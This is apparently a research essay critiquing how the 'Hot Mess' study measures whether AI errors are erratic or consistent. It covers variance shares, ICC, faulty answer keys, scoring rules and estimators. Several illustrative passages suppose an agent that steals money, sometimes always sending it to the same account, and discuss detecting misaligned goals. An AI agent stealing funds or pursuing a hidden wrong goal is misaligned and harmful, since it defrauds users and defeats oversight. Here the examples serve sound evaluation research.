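The intraclass correlation (ICC) describes where a model falls in this range. It is the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between items and not between runs on one item. Let m be the average pass rate. The variance of all the passes and failures together is m(1 − m), and it splits exactly into the variance of the pass rates between items and the average variance within an item. (*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to their prompts, splits the variance in correctness in the same way.) The part within items is (1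 − ICC) × m(1 − m), and dividing it by the total error, 1 − m, gives

pooled share = m × (1 − ICC)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 across models on GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents. An agent that passed half its tasks would have a variance share of 0.35 at the lowest ICC and 0.11 at the highest. For pass-or-fail items, the pooled share cannot exceed the average pass rate.

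This helps interpret the finding that the share rises with task length. Variance depends on the pass rate, so anything correlated with difficulty will tend to correlate with variance. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), a study of problem length and failure, faced this issue when it compared how much models disagreed. When most problems are hard, anything that makes failure more common will tend to look as if it reduces disagreement, so the study gave little weight to the raw correlations.

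On SWE-bench, agents failed more unit tests on tasks that took more actions. That alone would have lowered the variance share, but the share rose on those tasks. The ICC must therefore have fallen, which means that more of the failures on long tasks came from unit tests that the agent could sometimes pass, and so might pass on another attempt. The rise reflects how the agents behaved on those tasks, and higher pass rates can't explain it.

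The comparison of longer and shorter runs on the same items is harder to explain away for a similar reason. Accuracy hardly differed between the longer and shorter halves, so on SWE-bench the longer runs' pass rates must have been less spread out over the unit tests. Another possibility on multiple-choice questions is that the wrong answers became more varied. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests this could happen because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options seem plausible. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, the variance share of its error is 0.60. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the share rises to 0.73 at the same accuracy.

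### A hypothesis about easy and hard questions

The spread of pass rates might also explain why, in the Qwen3 models, the variance share fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise with size on hard ones. Perhaps a larger model answers nearly all the easy questions reliably, so most of its remaining errors come from a few questions it always gets wrong, either because the answer key is mistaken or because the model learned something false. Among the hard questions, there may be many that a smaller model always gets wrong and a larger one sometimes gets right.

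Here is an invented example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, scored only as right or wrong:

| | Always wrong | Sometimes right | Always right | Average pass rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 15 | 30 (80% of runs) | 55 | 79% | 0.23 |
| Easy, large model | 5 | 5 (80% of runs) | 90 | 94% | 0.13 |
| Hard, small model | 30 | 70 (50% of runs) | 0 | 35% | 0.27 |
| Hard, large model | 5 | 60 (60% of runs) | 35 | 71% | 0.50 |

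Squared bias falls by a factor of about three on both kinds of question. Variance falls by a factor of six on the easy questions but only by about a fifth on the hard ones. This pattern closely resembles the one Hägele and colleagues found, and it comes from ordinary learning, as questions move from always wrong to sometimes right to always right. On the hard questions, the large model is right more often and is less erratic, but the variance share of its error nearly doubles.

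Graham and colleagues make a related argument about the logarithmic version of the measure. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong add to its total error but not to its variance, so they lower the variance share of its error. If a stronger model solves those questions, its share can rise even if it changes its answers less often. They think this alone could produce the trend with model size.

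The four measures that fell with size in their reanalysis fit the hypothesis, but they are averages and don't show how many questions moved from one column of the table to another. Hägele and colleagues have released their data, so anybody could count the questions that moved. If the hypothesis is right, the number of hard questions that a model always gets wrong should fall steeply with size, while many hard questions remain in the middle column. If that number hardly changes and the wrong answers become more varied instead, the hypothesis is wrong, and the rising variance share would be better evidence that larger models make more erratic mistakes.

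### What averaging and retrying can repair

The share does answer one practical question exactly, which is how much of the error ensembling could remove. Because averaging E independent runs reduces only the variance,

fraction of error removed = share × (1 − 1/E)

Averaging two runs removes half of the variance, averaging four removes three-quarters, and averaging 32 removes about 97%. Averaging can't remove more than the variance, so the variance share is the largest fraction of the error that it can remove. The share predicts the effect of averaging, as heritability in the breeder's equation predicts the effect of selection.

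Hägele and colleagues' ensembling experiment with o4-mini is consistent with this. Theory predicts the same result for independent runs of any system, so the experiment checks the method rather than revealing how o4-mini fails.

The limit applies only to averaging, and other ways of combining runs can do better or worse. Suppose a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. Its variance share is 0.6, so averaging can remove at most 60% of the Brier error, but the most common answer across many runs will almost always be right. If the model instead picks one particular wrong option the other 60% of the time, its variance share is 0.4. Averaging still helps, but choosing the most common answer would make the model wrong almost every time.

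Averaging two computer programs also has no clear meaning. For coding agents, the more natural remedy is to retry after a failure, provided that somebody can recognise the failure. One retry solves a fraction of failed tasks equal to the pooled share, and further retries can solve more. The pass rates that Bjarnason and colleagues report for one and five attempts imply that up to four retries would solve about 28% of the tasks that DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, failed on the first attempt, and about 35% for Devstral-2, a stronger one. The models' pooled shares for whole tasks can't exceed these percentages, since one retry can't solve more tasks than four can.

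Both remedies require a fresh start, which an agent can't get once it has sent a payment to the wrong account. A share of 0.9 would mean that nine out of ten such failures wouldn't happen on a second run from the same starting point. This helps if the agent can practice the task in a simulation, or if several runs can each propose a payment before anybody sends one.

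## How the share depends on the tasks and the source of variation

The variance share is a guide to what reruns will do only on the tasks that produced it. Suppose an agent passes each of ten unit tests in 90% of runs. Every test has a variance of 0.09 and an error of 0.1, so the share is 0.90. Now replace one of them with an impossible test, which checks for a file that doesn't exist. The agent fails it every time, so it adds an error of 1 and no variance:

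share = (9 × 0.09) / (9 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.81 / 1.9 = 0.43

The share has more than halved, although the agent is the same. Adding a test that the agent always passes would not have changed the share, because such a test adds neither variance nor error.

One impossible test matters more for better agents:

| Pass rate on the sound tests | Share on ten sound tests | Share on nine sound tests and one impossible test |
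|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The agent that passes 99% of the time has so little other error that the impossible test accounts for over 90% of the total. If a benchmark contains a few impossible items, models will seem to fail more consistently as they master the others, regardless of any change in their goals.

### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose a model answers 95 questions correctly in 97% of runs and five more correctly in every run, but the key is wrong for those five. The variance share of its errors is 0.97 on the 95 sound questions but 0.35 on all 100, because the five questions it answers most reliably count as consistent errors.

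Real benchmarks have enough faulty questions for this to matter. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Over 9% of the questions they checked were faulty, presumably because small subjects with many mistakes counted as much as large ones. Hägele and colleagues also took 100 questions from each subject, so the higher figure is probably closer to the rate in their test.

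In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong answer key. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all 100 questions but 93% on the 43 sound ones, so about 40 of its 43 errors were on faulty questions. When Gema and colleagues left out the faulty questions, its rank among the models tested rose from 16th to first.

Some faults in the questions can raise the share. A question may have two right options, but the answer key lists only one. A model that picks each option half the time is always right, but its share on that question is 0.5. Unclear questions can also make answers vary, if a model reads them differently on different runs.

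The evidence for GPQA comes from its Diamond subset, which includes only questions that both expert checkers could answer. Other experts reviewed the 198 Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of solutions with planted errors. *FindTheFlaws* marks seven of the questions as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. Questions outside the subset may well be less reliable.

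*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to find suspicious questions. It flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions, on which weaker models seem to answer almost at random while stronger models agree on an option that isn't the key's answer. The paper treats the key as correct and suggests that the models fell for a plausible wrong option, as GPQA's writers intended non-experts to do. Whether or not the key is correct, the variance share of error on such a question falls as models get stronger. This alone doesn't show that the stronger models have acquired a consistent wrong aim.

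Programming tasks can be faulty too, for example when a unit test rejects a correct repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Hägele and colleagues used a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI also found design problems in it.

Faulty items can distort a comparison between models even when all the models face the same ones, because the effect of an impossible test depends on how well a model does on everything else. This distortion could even create a trend with model size.

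### Length and difficulty

The choice of questions also complicates the finding that the share rises with the length of a model's reasoning, because questions that take longer reasoning tend to be harder. Hägele and colleagues combine the two in their summary for a wider audience, writing that incoherence comes to dominate "as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer".

"Harder" here means harder for models. People rated the difficulty of GPQA's questions, and models reasoned for about equally long on questions in the three hardest categories. But models from different companies tended to reason longest about the same questions.

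Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, in groups of about 15, which removes that difference in difficulty. The comparison doesn't explain why the variance share was higher in the longer runs when accuracy was nearly the same.

Suppose a model answers two questions, A and B. In its shorter runs, it always gets A right and B wrong. In its longer runs, it gets A right 70% of the time and B right 30% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both groups, but the variance share is 0 for the shorter runs and 0.42 for the longer ones.

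A model might behave like this if it has one most likely answer to each question, which it gives quickly in some runs and reconsiders in others. Longer reasoning would then reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than cause the variation. The experiment with reasoning budgets gives this explanation some support, since letting models reason for longer didn't generally raise the share. But a larger budget may also help a model correct its mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

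The worked examples in the prompt could also have contributed to the GPQA result, if some sets of examples made the model both reason longer and change its answer. That wouldn't explain the similar result on SWE-bench, which had no such examples.

One critic's alternative explanation is that long arguments can justify more of the answer options, whichever model is answering. The results for Qwen3 on GPQA fit this rather well. At a given length of reasoning, models of every size had nearly the same variance share, and the share rose with length at nearly the same rate for all of them, although the larger models were more accurate.

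But the explanation doesn't cover everything. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest share on short tasks and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less, so the model matters too. A unit test also has only two outcomes, so a long run can't make extra wrong options look plausible. Even if the critic is right about exam questions, the finding could still help predict errors. If longer tasks leave more room for different answers, an AI will still make more scattered errors on them, though users shouldn't attribute those errors to the AI's character.

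Squared bias also rose with length on GPQA, which complicates the objection that harder tasks produce more mistakes but don't necessarily make a wrong goal more damaging. Because GPQA consists of science questions, missing knowledge most likely caused that rise.

Suppose a wrong goal adds an average of 0.02 to an agent's squared bias on both short and long tasks. Missing knowledge adds 0.08 on short tasks and 0.18 on long ones, while the variance rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The variance share then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the goal's part of the total error falls from 10% to about 3%, even though the goal causes as much error per task as before. This objection accepts that the share rises with task length, and explains why we should expect that whether or not the agent has a wrong goal.

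### What changes between runs

The share also depends on what the researchers allow to change from one run to the next. The Hot Mess experiments differ in this respect:

| Experiment | What differs between runs |
|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Ten sets of worked examples, with three random draws for each |
| GPQA with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 | Random draws only |
| Safety questions | Random draws only |
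| SWE-bench Verified | Random draws, plus any variation in the tools or their timing |
| Synthetic optimizer | 4,096 starting points, with no random draws |

Counting the prompt as a source of variation can change the share substantially. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly after five of the ten sets of examples and always gives the same wrong answer after the other five. Its pass rate over all 30 runs is 50%, so the share is 0.5. If we instead treat the question with each set of examples as a separate item, the model never varies and its share is 0. The higher figure is relevant to a company whose customers write their own prompts, and the lower one to a programmer who uses a single prompt.

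In one analysis, Hägele and colleagues separated these sources by counting how many GPQA questions had at least one answer change with random sampling, with different examples, or with both together.

The sources of variation also differ between models on the same benchmark. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 tended to copy the worked examples for GPQA, which contain no reasoning, so they often skipped the reasoning. The researchers therefore gave these models no examples, so the models' variance on GPQA, unlike Qwen3's, doesn't include the effect of changing the examples.

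In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much different sources contribute to the uncertainty in average scores on two benchmarks. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%. On AILuminate, where AI judges decide whether chatbots' replies are safe, 73% was connected with the choice of judge.

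Repeating the same call to a judge gave a lot of noise in single verdicts, but this noise mostly cancels out in the average, where it made up less than 0.5% of the uncertainty. So the same source can account for a large share of the variation in single verdicts and a tiny share in their average. The noise also depended on the subject, with the variance between repeats about 33 times as large for replies about sex crimes as for replies giving specialised advice.

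The source of variation can even be the choice of model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 discussions between company managers and financial analysts. Differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variation when the models scored how positive the managers sounded, but only 4% when they worked out the fraction of words that were specific details such as names and dates. The models and texts were the same in both cases, so a high or low share in this study reflects the combination of models, texts and question.

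The synthetic optimizer experiment is furthest from the usual meaning of "runs". It has no random draws, so a second attempt from the same starting point should follow exactly the same path. If we treated each starting point as an item, as we treat each question on GPQA, the variance and its share would both be 0 for transformers of every size. Differences between starting points are reasonable to study, but they aren't inconsistency between attempts at one task.

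A high share is also hard to interpret in this experiment. The program that the transformers copied takes steps of a fixed length, so when it reaches the lowest point it can't stop there and keeps stepping back and forth across it. Its paths from different starting points should therefore end closely scattered around the lowest point, with a tiny error that is almost all variance. A transformer that copied the program perfectly would have a share near 1, so the share may have risen with size simply because the larger transformers were better copies.

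### The intraclass correlation

In December 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues proposed another variance share, the intraclass correlation (ICC), as a standard measure of how stable an agent's results are. They take a high ICC, where most of the variance is between items, to mean that the agent behaves consistently.

Their case starts from the problem that most benchmarks report a single accuracy figure from a single run. They describe two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with an ICC of 0.30. The second agent is much less predictable on any given question, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in a larger system. The ICC can also help researchers decide how many runs they need. In the paper's tests, it stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on more structured tasks and after about 32 on harder ones.

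If two agents have the same accuracy on the same items, their intraclass correlations (ICCs) can be used to compare how much their results vary between runs, because the variance between runs is roughly (1 − ICC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The comparison becomes unreliable when the items or the accuracy differ.

Suppose an agent passes ten tasks 40% of the time and another ten tasks 60% of the time. Its ICC is 0.04. Adding ten easy tasks that it always passes and ten hard ones that it always fails raises the ICC to 0.52. That moves the agent from "poor" to "moderate" reliability on the scale that Mustahsan and colleagues use, even though it is just as inconsistent on the original 20 tasks. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a low ICC may mean only that the tasks differ too little in difficulty.

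Their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, two OpenAI models with web search, show what happens when accuracy differs. GAIA tests general-purpose agents at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES tests finding and combining information from several documents. The models made 64 runs at each question. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracies and ICCs, and each cell gives GPT-4o first and GPT-5 second.

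| Test | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.7% → 62.3% | 0.561 → 0.774 | 0.077 → 0.053 | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| GAIA Level 2 | 23.2% → 54.2% | 0.662 → 0.745 | 0.060 → 0.063 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| GAIA Level 3 | 6.6% → 44.2% | 0.304 → 0.629 | 0.043 → 0.092 | 0.05 → 0.16 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% → 77.3% | 0.735 → 0.496 | 0.061 → 0.088 | 0.17 → 0.39 |

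The ICC on GAIA Level 3 doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as dramatically more consistent. But the variance between runs on the same question also doubled. The chance that two such runs give different results is twice this variance, so it rose from about 9% to about 18%. GPT-4o had little variance because it nearly always failed.

The ICC rose because pass rates differed much more between questions for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. The published variance between questions grew more than eightfold, from 0.019 to 0.160, while the variance between runs only doubled. Calculating the variance between runs from these figures instead of from accuracy gives almost the same result, 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. With only 26 questions at this level, neither estimate is very precise.

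GPT-5 was more predictable than GPT-4o in one sense. If it had had the same 44.2% chance of passing every Level 3 question, its variance between runs would have been about 0.25. Its actual variance was 37% of that. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o was 70%. Knowing each model's pass rate on every question would therefore help more in predicting GPT-5's results. But someone who runs each model twice on one of these questions should still expect more disagreement between the two GPT-5 runs.

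On FRAMES, the variance between runs also rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the ICC fell, and the same study describes GPT-5 as the less stable model. GPT-5 had nearly the same variance between runs on FRAMES as on GAIA Level 3. Its ICC was lower on FRAMES mainly because its pass rates varied less from task to task.

Measured by error-incoherence, GPT-5 is the more incoherent model on all four tests, including the three GAIA levels where it is the more consistent one by the ICC. The results differ because the ICC compares the variance between runs with the total variance in scores, while error-incoherence compares it with the error, which fell as GPT-5 solved more questions.

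Mustahsan and colleagues also propose that when one agent replaces another inside a larger system, a gain in accuracy should be trusted only if the ICC improves too, to rule out gains that come from lucky runs. On GAIA Level 3, though, the confidence intervals for accuracy already do this, since they don't overlap (1.0% to 12.2% for GPT-4o and 28.1% to 60.4% for GPT-5). The rule can also reject an agent that does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest. Suppose the old agent always passes half of its tasks and never passes the other half, so its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. The new agent still always passes the first half and now passes each of the other tasks in every second run. Its accuracy rises to 75%, but its ICC falls to 0.33.

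## How the share depends on the scoring rule and hides the size of the error

The same model, tasks and runs can give different variance shares under different scoring rules, the formulas that turn an outcome and a target into an error. Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic rule for their main multiple-choice results. On some questions, this rule gives a share of 1 where squared error gives 0.6.

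### The logarithmic rule

Under this rule the error of a run is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the right option. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. The average error over many runs splits into two parts:

error = D(target ‖ average) + average of D(average ‖ run)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D(a ‖ b) is the sum of a × ln(a/b) over all the options. The first part corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

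The "average" in this formula is whichever one makes the variance term as small as possible, which *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) proves is necessary for an exact split. For squared error, it is the ordinary mean. For the logarithmic rule, it is a geometric mean: for each option, the nth root of the product of the probabilities from all n runs, rescaled so that the values for all options add up to 1.

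Here are two runs on a question with two options:

| | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The errors of the two runs are 0.11 and 0.69, and average 0.40. The squared bias is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. The variance is the remaining 0.11, so its share is 0.28. The Brier score, which uses squared distances, gives a share of 0.31 for the same runs. The two shares are close because neither run gave an extreme probability.

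### When a model names one option

A model that simply answers "B" gives B a probability of 1 and every other option 0. If B is wrong, the error is −ln 0, which is infinite. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescaling, so a definite wrong answer has an error of L = −ln(10⁻¹²), or about 27.6.

Let p be the probability that a run gives the right answer, and m the probability that it gives the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Only wrong runs cost anything, so the average error is (1 − p)L. An option that the model picks with probability q has a geometric mean of about e^(−(1 − q)L), because it gets a probability of about 1 in a fraction q of the runs and 10⁻¹² in the rest. These numbers are so small that the most common answer, with e^(−(1 − m)L), dwarfs the others. The variance is minus the logarithm of their sum, which is therefore about (1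 − m)L. As the added constant shrinks towards zero,

share → (1 − m) / (1 − p)

If a model picks the correct option out of two 60% of the time, m and p are both 0.6 and the limiting share is 1. With the constant of 10⁻¹², that share is 0.9996. The Brier share is 0.6.

| Behaviour on one question | Right | Logarithmic share (limit) | Brier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, usually right | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
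| Two options, usually wrong | 40% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Two options, nearly always wrong | 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Four options, guesses evenly | 25% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Four options, never right, scattered mistakes | 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Never right, always the same mistake | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In this limit, the squared bias is (m − p)L, which is zero whenever the right answer is the most common one. If we score "steals the money" and "doesn't steal" as two options, an agent that steals in 40% of its runs has almost no squared bias under the logarithmic rule, even if it always sends the money to the same account.

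This affects the results on model size. Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models stated a probability for every option in the main experiments, but Qwen3 named one letter per run. Qwen3's logarithmic share therefore mostly reflects how much of the error falls on questions where the most common answer is right, or where no wrong answer is much more common than the right one.

For models that do state probabilities, one confident mistake can account for most of the error on a question. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.9 in 29 runs and 0 in one run, the average error is 1.02, and that one run contributes 90% of it. With an added constant of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹², the average error would be 0.56. The question's variance share would fall only from 0.74 to 0.69, but the question would count for about half as much in the pooled total. Heskes notes that rules with an exact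 split are inherently sensitive to outliers.

### What averaging removes

For squared error, the variance share is the largest fraction of the error that averaging many runs can remove. For logarithmic error, this holds only if we average the probabilities geometrically. If half of a model's runs give the right option a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5, the average error is 0.40. Ordinary averaging produces a probability of 0.7, which has an error of 0.36. That removes 11% of the error, although the variance share is 28%.

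Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove in general that averaging the logarithms of probabilities reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, whereas ordinary averaging can raise or lower the bias. Ordinary averaging raises the squared bias from 0.29 to 0.36 in the example, but would lower it from 1.39 to 1.20 if the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.5.

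This offers a second explanation for a small anomaly in the ensembling experiment with o4-mini. Under the logarithmic rule, squared bias fell slightly as Hägele and colleagues averaged more runs, though they had expected it to stay the same. They attribute this to the added constant and show the Brier score in their main text instead. The constant may well contribute, but they took ordinary averages of the probabilities, which could have changed the squared bias even without it.

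### Measures that give no share

Accuracy corresponds to 0/1 loss, which scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. Here the "average" must itself be one of the answers, so it is the most common answer and not a number such as 0.6. Hägele and colleagues use a decomposition by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. The squared bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the chance that a run differs from the most common answer. Then

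error = squared bias + a × variance

With two options, a is 1 when the most common answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. It is negative in the second case because any run that gives the other answer must be right.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Question 2, right 10% of the time | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

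The totals for squared bias and variance add up to 1.2, but the error is 1.0. On the second question, more variance means less error, so variance can't be part of the error there. Hägele and colleagues therefore report the two quantities for 0/1 loss without calculating a share.

Better definitions of bias and variance won't solve this. Heskes asks for a split in which the variance doesn't depend on the target, the bias depends only on the target and the average outcome, and the parts add up to the error. He proves that only one family of scoring rules allows such a split. This family is a slight generalisation of Bregman divergences, and it includes squared error and the logarithmic rule but excludes 0/1 loss and absolute distance.

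The free-form safety answers lack a share for a different reason. They have no target from which to measure bias. The embedding of an ideal answer (the list of numbers that represents its meaning) could serve as the target, but a model that gave an equally good answer in other words would then look biased. Differences in wording also increase the spread of the embeddings, so the spread can be large even when a model takes the same position every time.

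### Agreement about trends

Hägele and colleagues find the same trends under each scoring rule they use. As reasoning got longer on GPQA, squared bias and variance both rose under the logarithmic rule, the Brier score and 0/1 loss, and variance rose faster. The variance share rose under both of the rules for which it can be calculated.

The scoring rules can disagree even about whether the variance share rises or falls, so this agreement suggests that the trend with reasoning length isn't peculiar to one rule. For example, suppose a small model gets each of 21 two-option questions right half the time, while a larger one gets 20 of them right 90% of the time and always fails the last. From the small model to the larger one, the Brier share rises from 0.50 to 0.60, while the limiting logarithmic share falls from 1 to 0.67.

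Agreement about a trend doesn't settle the level, though. In the earlier invented example of 100 hard questions, the small model always failed 30 and the large one only 5. If each question has two options, the share rises with size under both rules:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier share | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic share (limit) | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Variance makes up most of both models' error under the logarithmic rule, but slightly less than half under the Brier score. In their summary for a wider audience, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that errors are "variance dominated on long tasks". Their evidence that variance's share rises with task length is robust to the choice of rule, but anyone claiming that variance dominates needs to name the rule.

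There is no general way to convert one share into the other. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023), which studies variation between trained models, proves that under the logarithmic rule the ratio of bias to variance can take any positive value. This holds even if the average prediction is perfectly calibrated, meaning that options it gives a 70% chance are right 70% of the time.

Small differences between the rules did appear for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on GPQA. When these models failed to produce a readable answer, Hägele and colleagues recorded equal probabilities for all four options. The logarithmic rule gives this a penalty of 1.39, a twentieth of the penalty for a definite wrong answer. The Brier score gives it 0.75, compared with 2 for a wrong answer. So the logarithmic rule penalizes a failure to answer much less, relative to a wrong answer, than the Brier score does.

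### A tiny error with a share near 1

Whatever the rule, dividing by the total error removes its size. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM's example of a highly "incoherent" model has a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. If we read the second number as the squared bias,

share = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) = 0.999

These are almost exactly the figures for an agent that fails a pass-or-fail task once in 1,000 runs. Its squared bias is 0.001², or 0.000001, and its variance is 0.001 × 0.999.

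Sohl-Dickstein thought this was "a much better position to be in" because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time.

It is a better position than most because the agent hardly ever fails, but the share doesn't support the claim about goals. The one failure in 1,000 might be a theft that always sends the money to the same account, and the share would still be 0.999. Recording the account number would barely help, because the Brier share would be 0.999 if every theft used the same account and 0.9995 if every theft used a different one. The limiting logarithmic share would be 1 in both cases.

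An agent that always fails the same one of 1,000 tasks and never fails the others has the same average error but a variance share of 0. Its developers could find that failure by testing each task once, whereas the first agent's failures would be harder to find but easier to fix by trying again. Neither agent is obviously safer, and which one has a wrong goal depends on what happens when they fail.

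### When both parts shrink

A share near 1 is also what we should expect in the long run if squared bias falls faster than variance, even when both fall towards zero. Hägele and colleagues fit power laws, in which a quantity falls by a fixed factor each time the model grows by a fixed factor. Let N be the size of the model:

squared bias = b × N^(−β)

variance = v × N^(−α)

share = 1 / (1 + (b/v) × N^(α − β))

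If β is larger than α, the term with N vanishes as N grows, and the share tends to 1. If β is smaller, the share tends to 0. If they are equal, the share never changes.

In the table below, squared bias starts at 0.4 and falls inversely with size, while variance starts at 0.1 and falls inversely with the square root of size. The last column shows the variance share if a squared bias of 0.0001 remains at every size.

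| Relative size | Squared bias | Variance | Share | Share with a permanent squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000000004 | 0.00001 | 0.9996 | 0.09 |

Variance falls by a factor of 10,000 from top to bottom, while its share of the error rises from a fifth to nearly all. Someone who saw only the share would think the models were becoming more erratic.

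The difference between exponents carries some information. In the synthetic optimizer experiment and on the hardest questions for Qwen3, squared bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance the "limiting factor" for larger models on those questions, which fairly describes where there is most room for improvement.

Extrapolating is riskier, as the last column shows. A permanent squared bias of 0.0001 is negligible in the smallest models but makes up most of the error in the largest. A faulty answer key or a badly chosen training objective could cause such a bias. Hägele and colleagues expect bias from the training objective to dominate once the other errors have gone. In that case, the share could rise in today's models and still be near 0 later on.

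### The type of error and its rate

Hägele and colleagues leave out size deliberately, because they want a measure that "disentangles error type and error rate".

When outcomes are numerical, the size of the errors can change without changing the share. The five answers between 104 and 112, with a target of 100, had a share of 0.11, and the share would be the same if each answer were ten times closer to the target. The synthetic optimizer's outcomes are also numerical, since a path can end any distance from the lowest point.

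For a single pass-or-fail item, the squared-error variance share equals the pass rate, so it adds no information beyond that rate. The logarithmic rule partly avoids this problem because its limiting share stays at 1 for every pass rate above one half, but it therefore treats an agent that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 49% of the time as the same type.

Ignoring the error rate is reasonable when someone has seen a failure and wants to know whether to try again, or when comparing two systems with about the same total error. But a forecast of how often something will happen needs the rate too. Suppose moving from short tasks to long ones raises the error from 0.01 to 0.1 and the variance share from 0.2 to 0.5. Squared bias, which measures consistent error, then grows about sixfold, from 0.008 to 0.05, even though it falls from 80% to 50% of the total.

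Something similar happened on GPQA as reasoning got longer. The forecast that future AI will be "less likely" to pursue a misaligned goal consistently is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that such failures will make up a smaller fraction of all failures, or that they will happen on a smaller fraction of tasks. The variance share is relevant only to the first reading.

### Estimates from a few runs

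The calculations so far use a system's true probabilities, but researchers have to estimate them. The average of n independent runs is itself slightly off, and its squared distance from the true average is V/n on average, where V is the variance. If B is the true squared bias, the simple estimates therefore come out on average at

estimated squared bias = B + V/n

estimated variance = V − V/n

The total is right, but some of the variance is counted in the bias term, B, instead of the variance term, V. If an agent passes each of many tests half the time, B and V are both 0.25 and the true variance share is 0.5. With three runs per test, the estimates are about 0.33 for B and 0.17 for V, which gives a share of 0.33. With thirty runs per test, the estimated share is 0.48.

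The standard correction for squared error divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n − 1 instead of n, which gives an unbiased estimate of the variance (one that is right on average). Subtracting this estimate from the total error gives the squared bias. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* uses this method. For pass-or-fail tests, the corrected squared bias is the fraction of pairs of runs in which both runs fail.

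Hägele and colleagues write that they know of no unbiased estimators for the logarithmic or Brier measures as they use them. But the Brier score is a squared distance, so the correction gives unbiased estimates of its squared bias and variance whenever the runs are independent.

The GPQA and MMLU runs aren't fully independent, because each set of worked examples was used for three of the 30 runs. If the examples completely determine the answer, the 30 runs give only ten independent results, and the simple estimate overstates squared bias by V/10 instead of V/30. Estimating squared bias only from pairs of runs with different examples corrects this.

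The remark is right about the share itself, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. If an agent that passes a test half the time takes it twice, both runs pass with probability 1/4, and the share is undefined. Exactly one run passes with probability 1/2, and the corrected share is 1. Both runs fail with probability 1/4, and the share is 0. The average of the defined values is 2/3, although the true share is 1/2. Hägele and colleagues keep this problem small by adding up variances and errors over many items before dividing.

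The logarithmic rule is harder to correct. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off* found no unbiased estimator for it and relied on more samples. With few runs, the sample's most common answer tends to look more common than it is, which makes the model seem more consistent. For a model that splits its answers evenly between two options, one of them right, the true logarithmic share is 0.95 with the constant of 10⁻¹². Thirty runs on each of many such questions would give only about 0.84, a much larger shortfall than the Brier score's.

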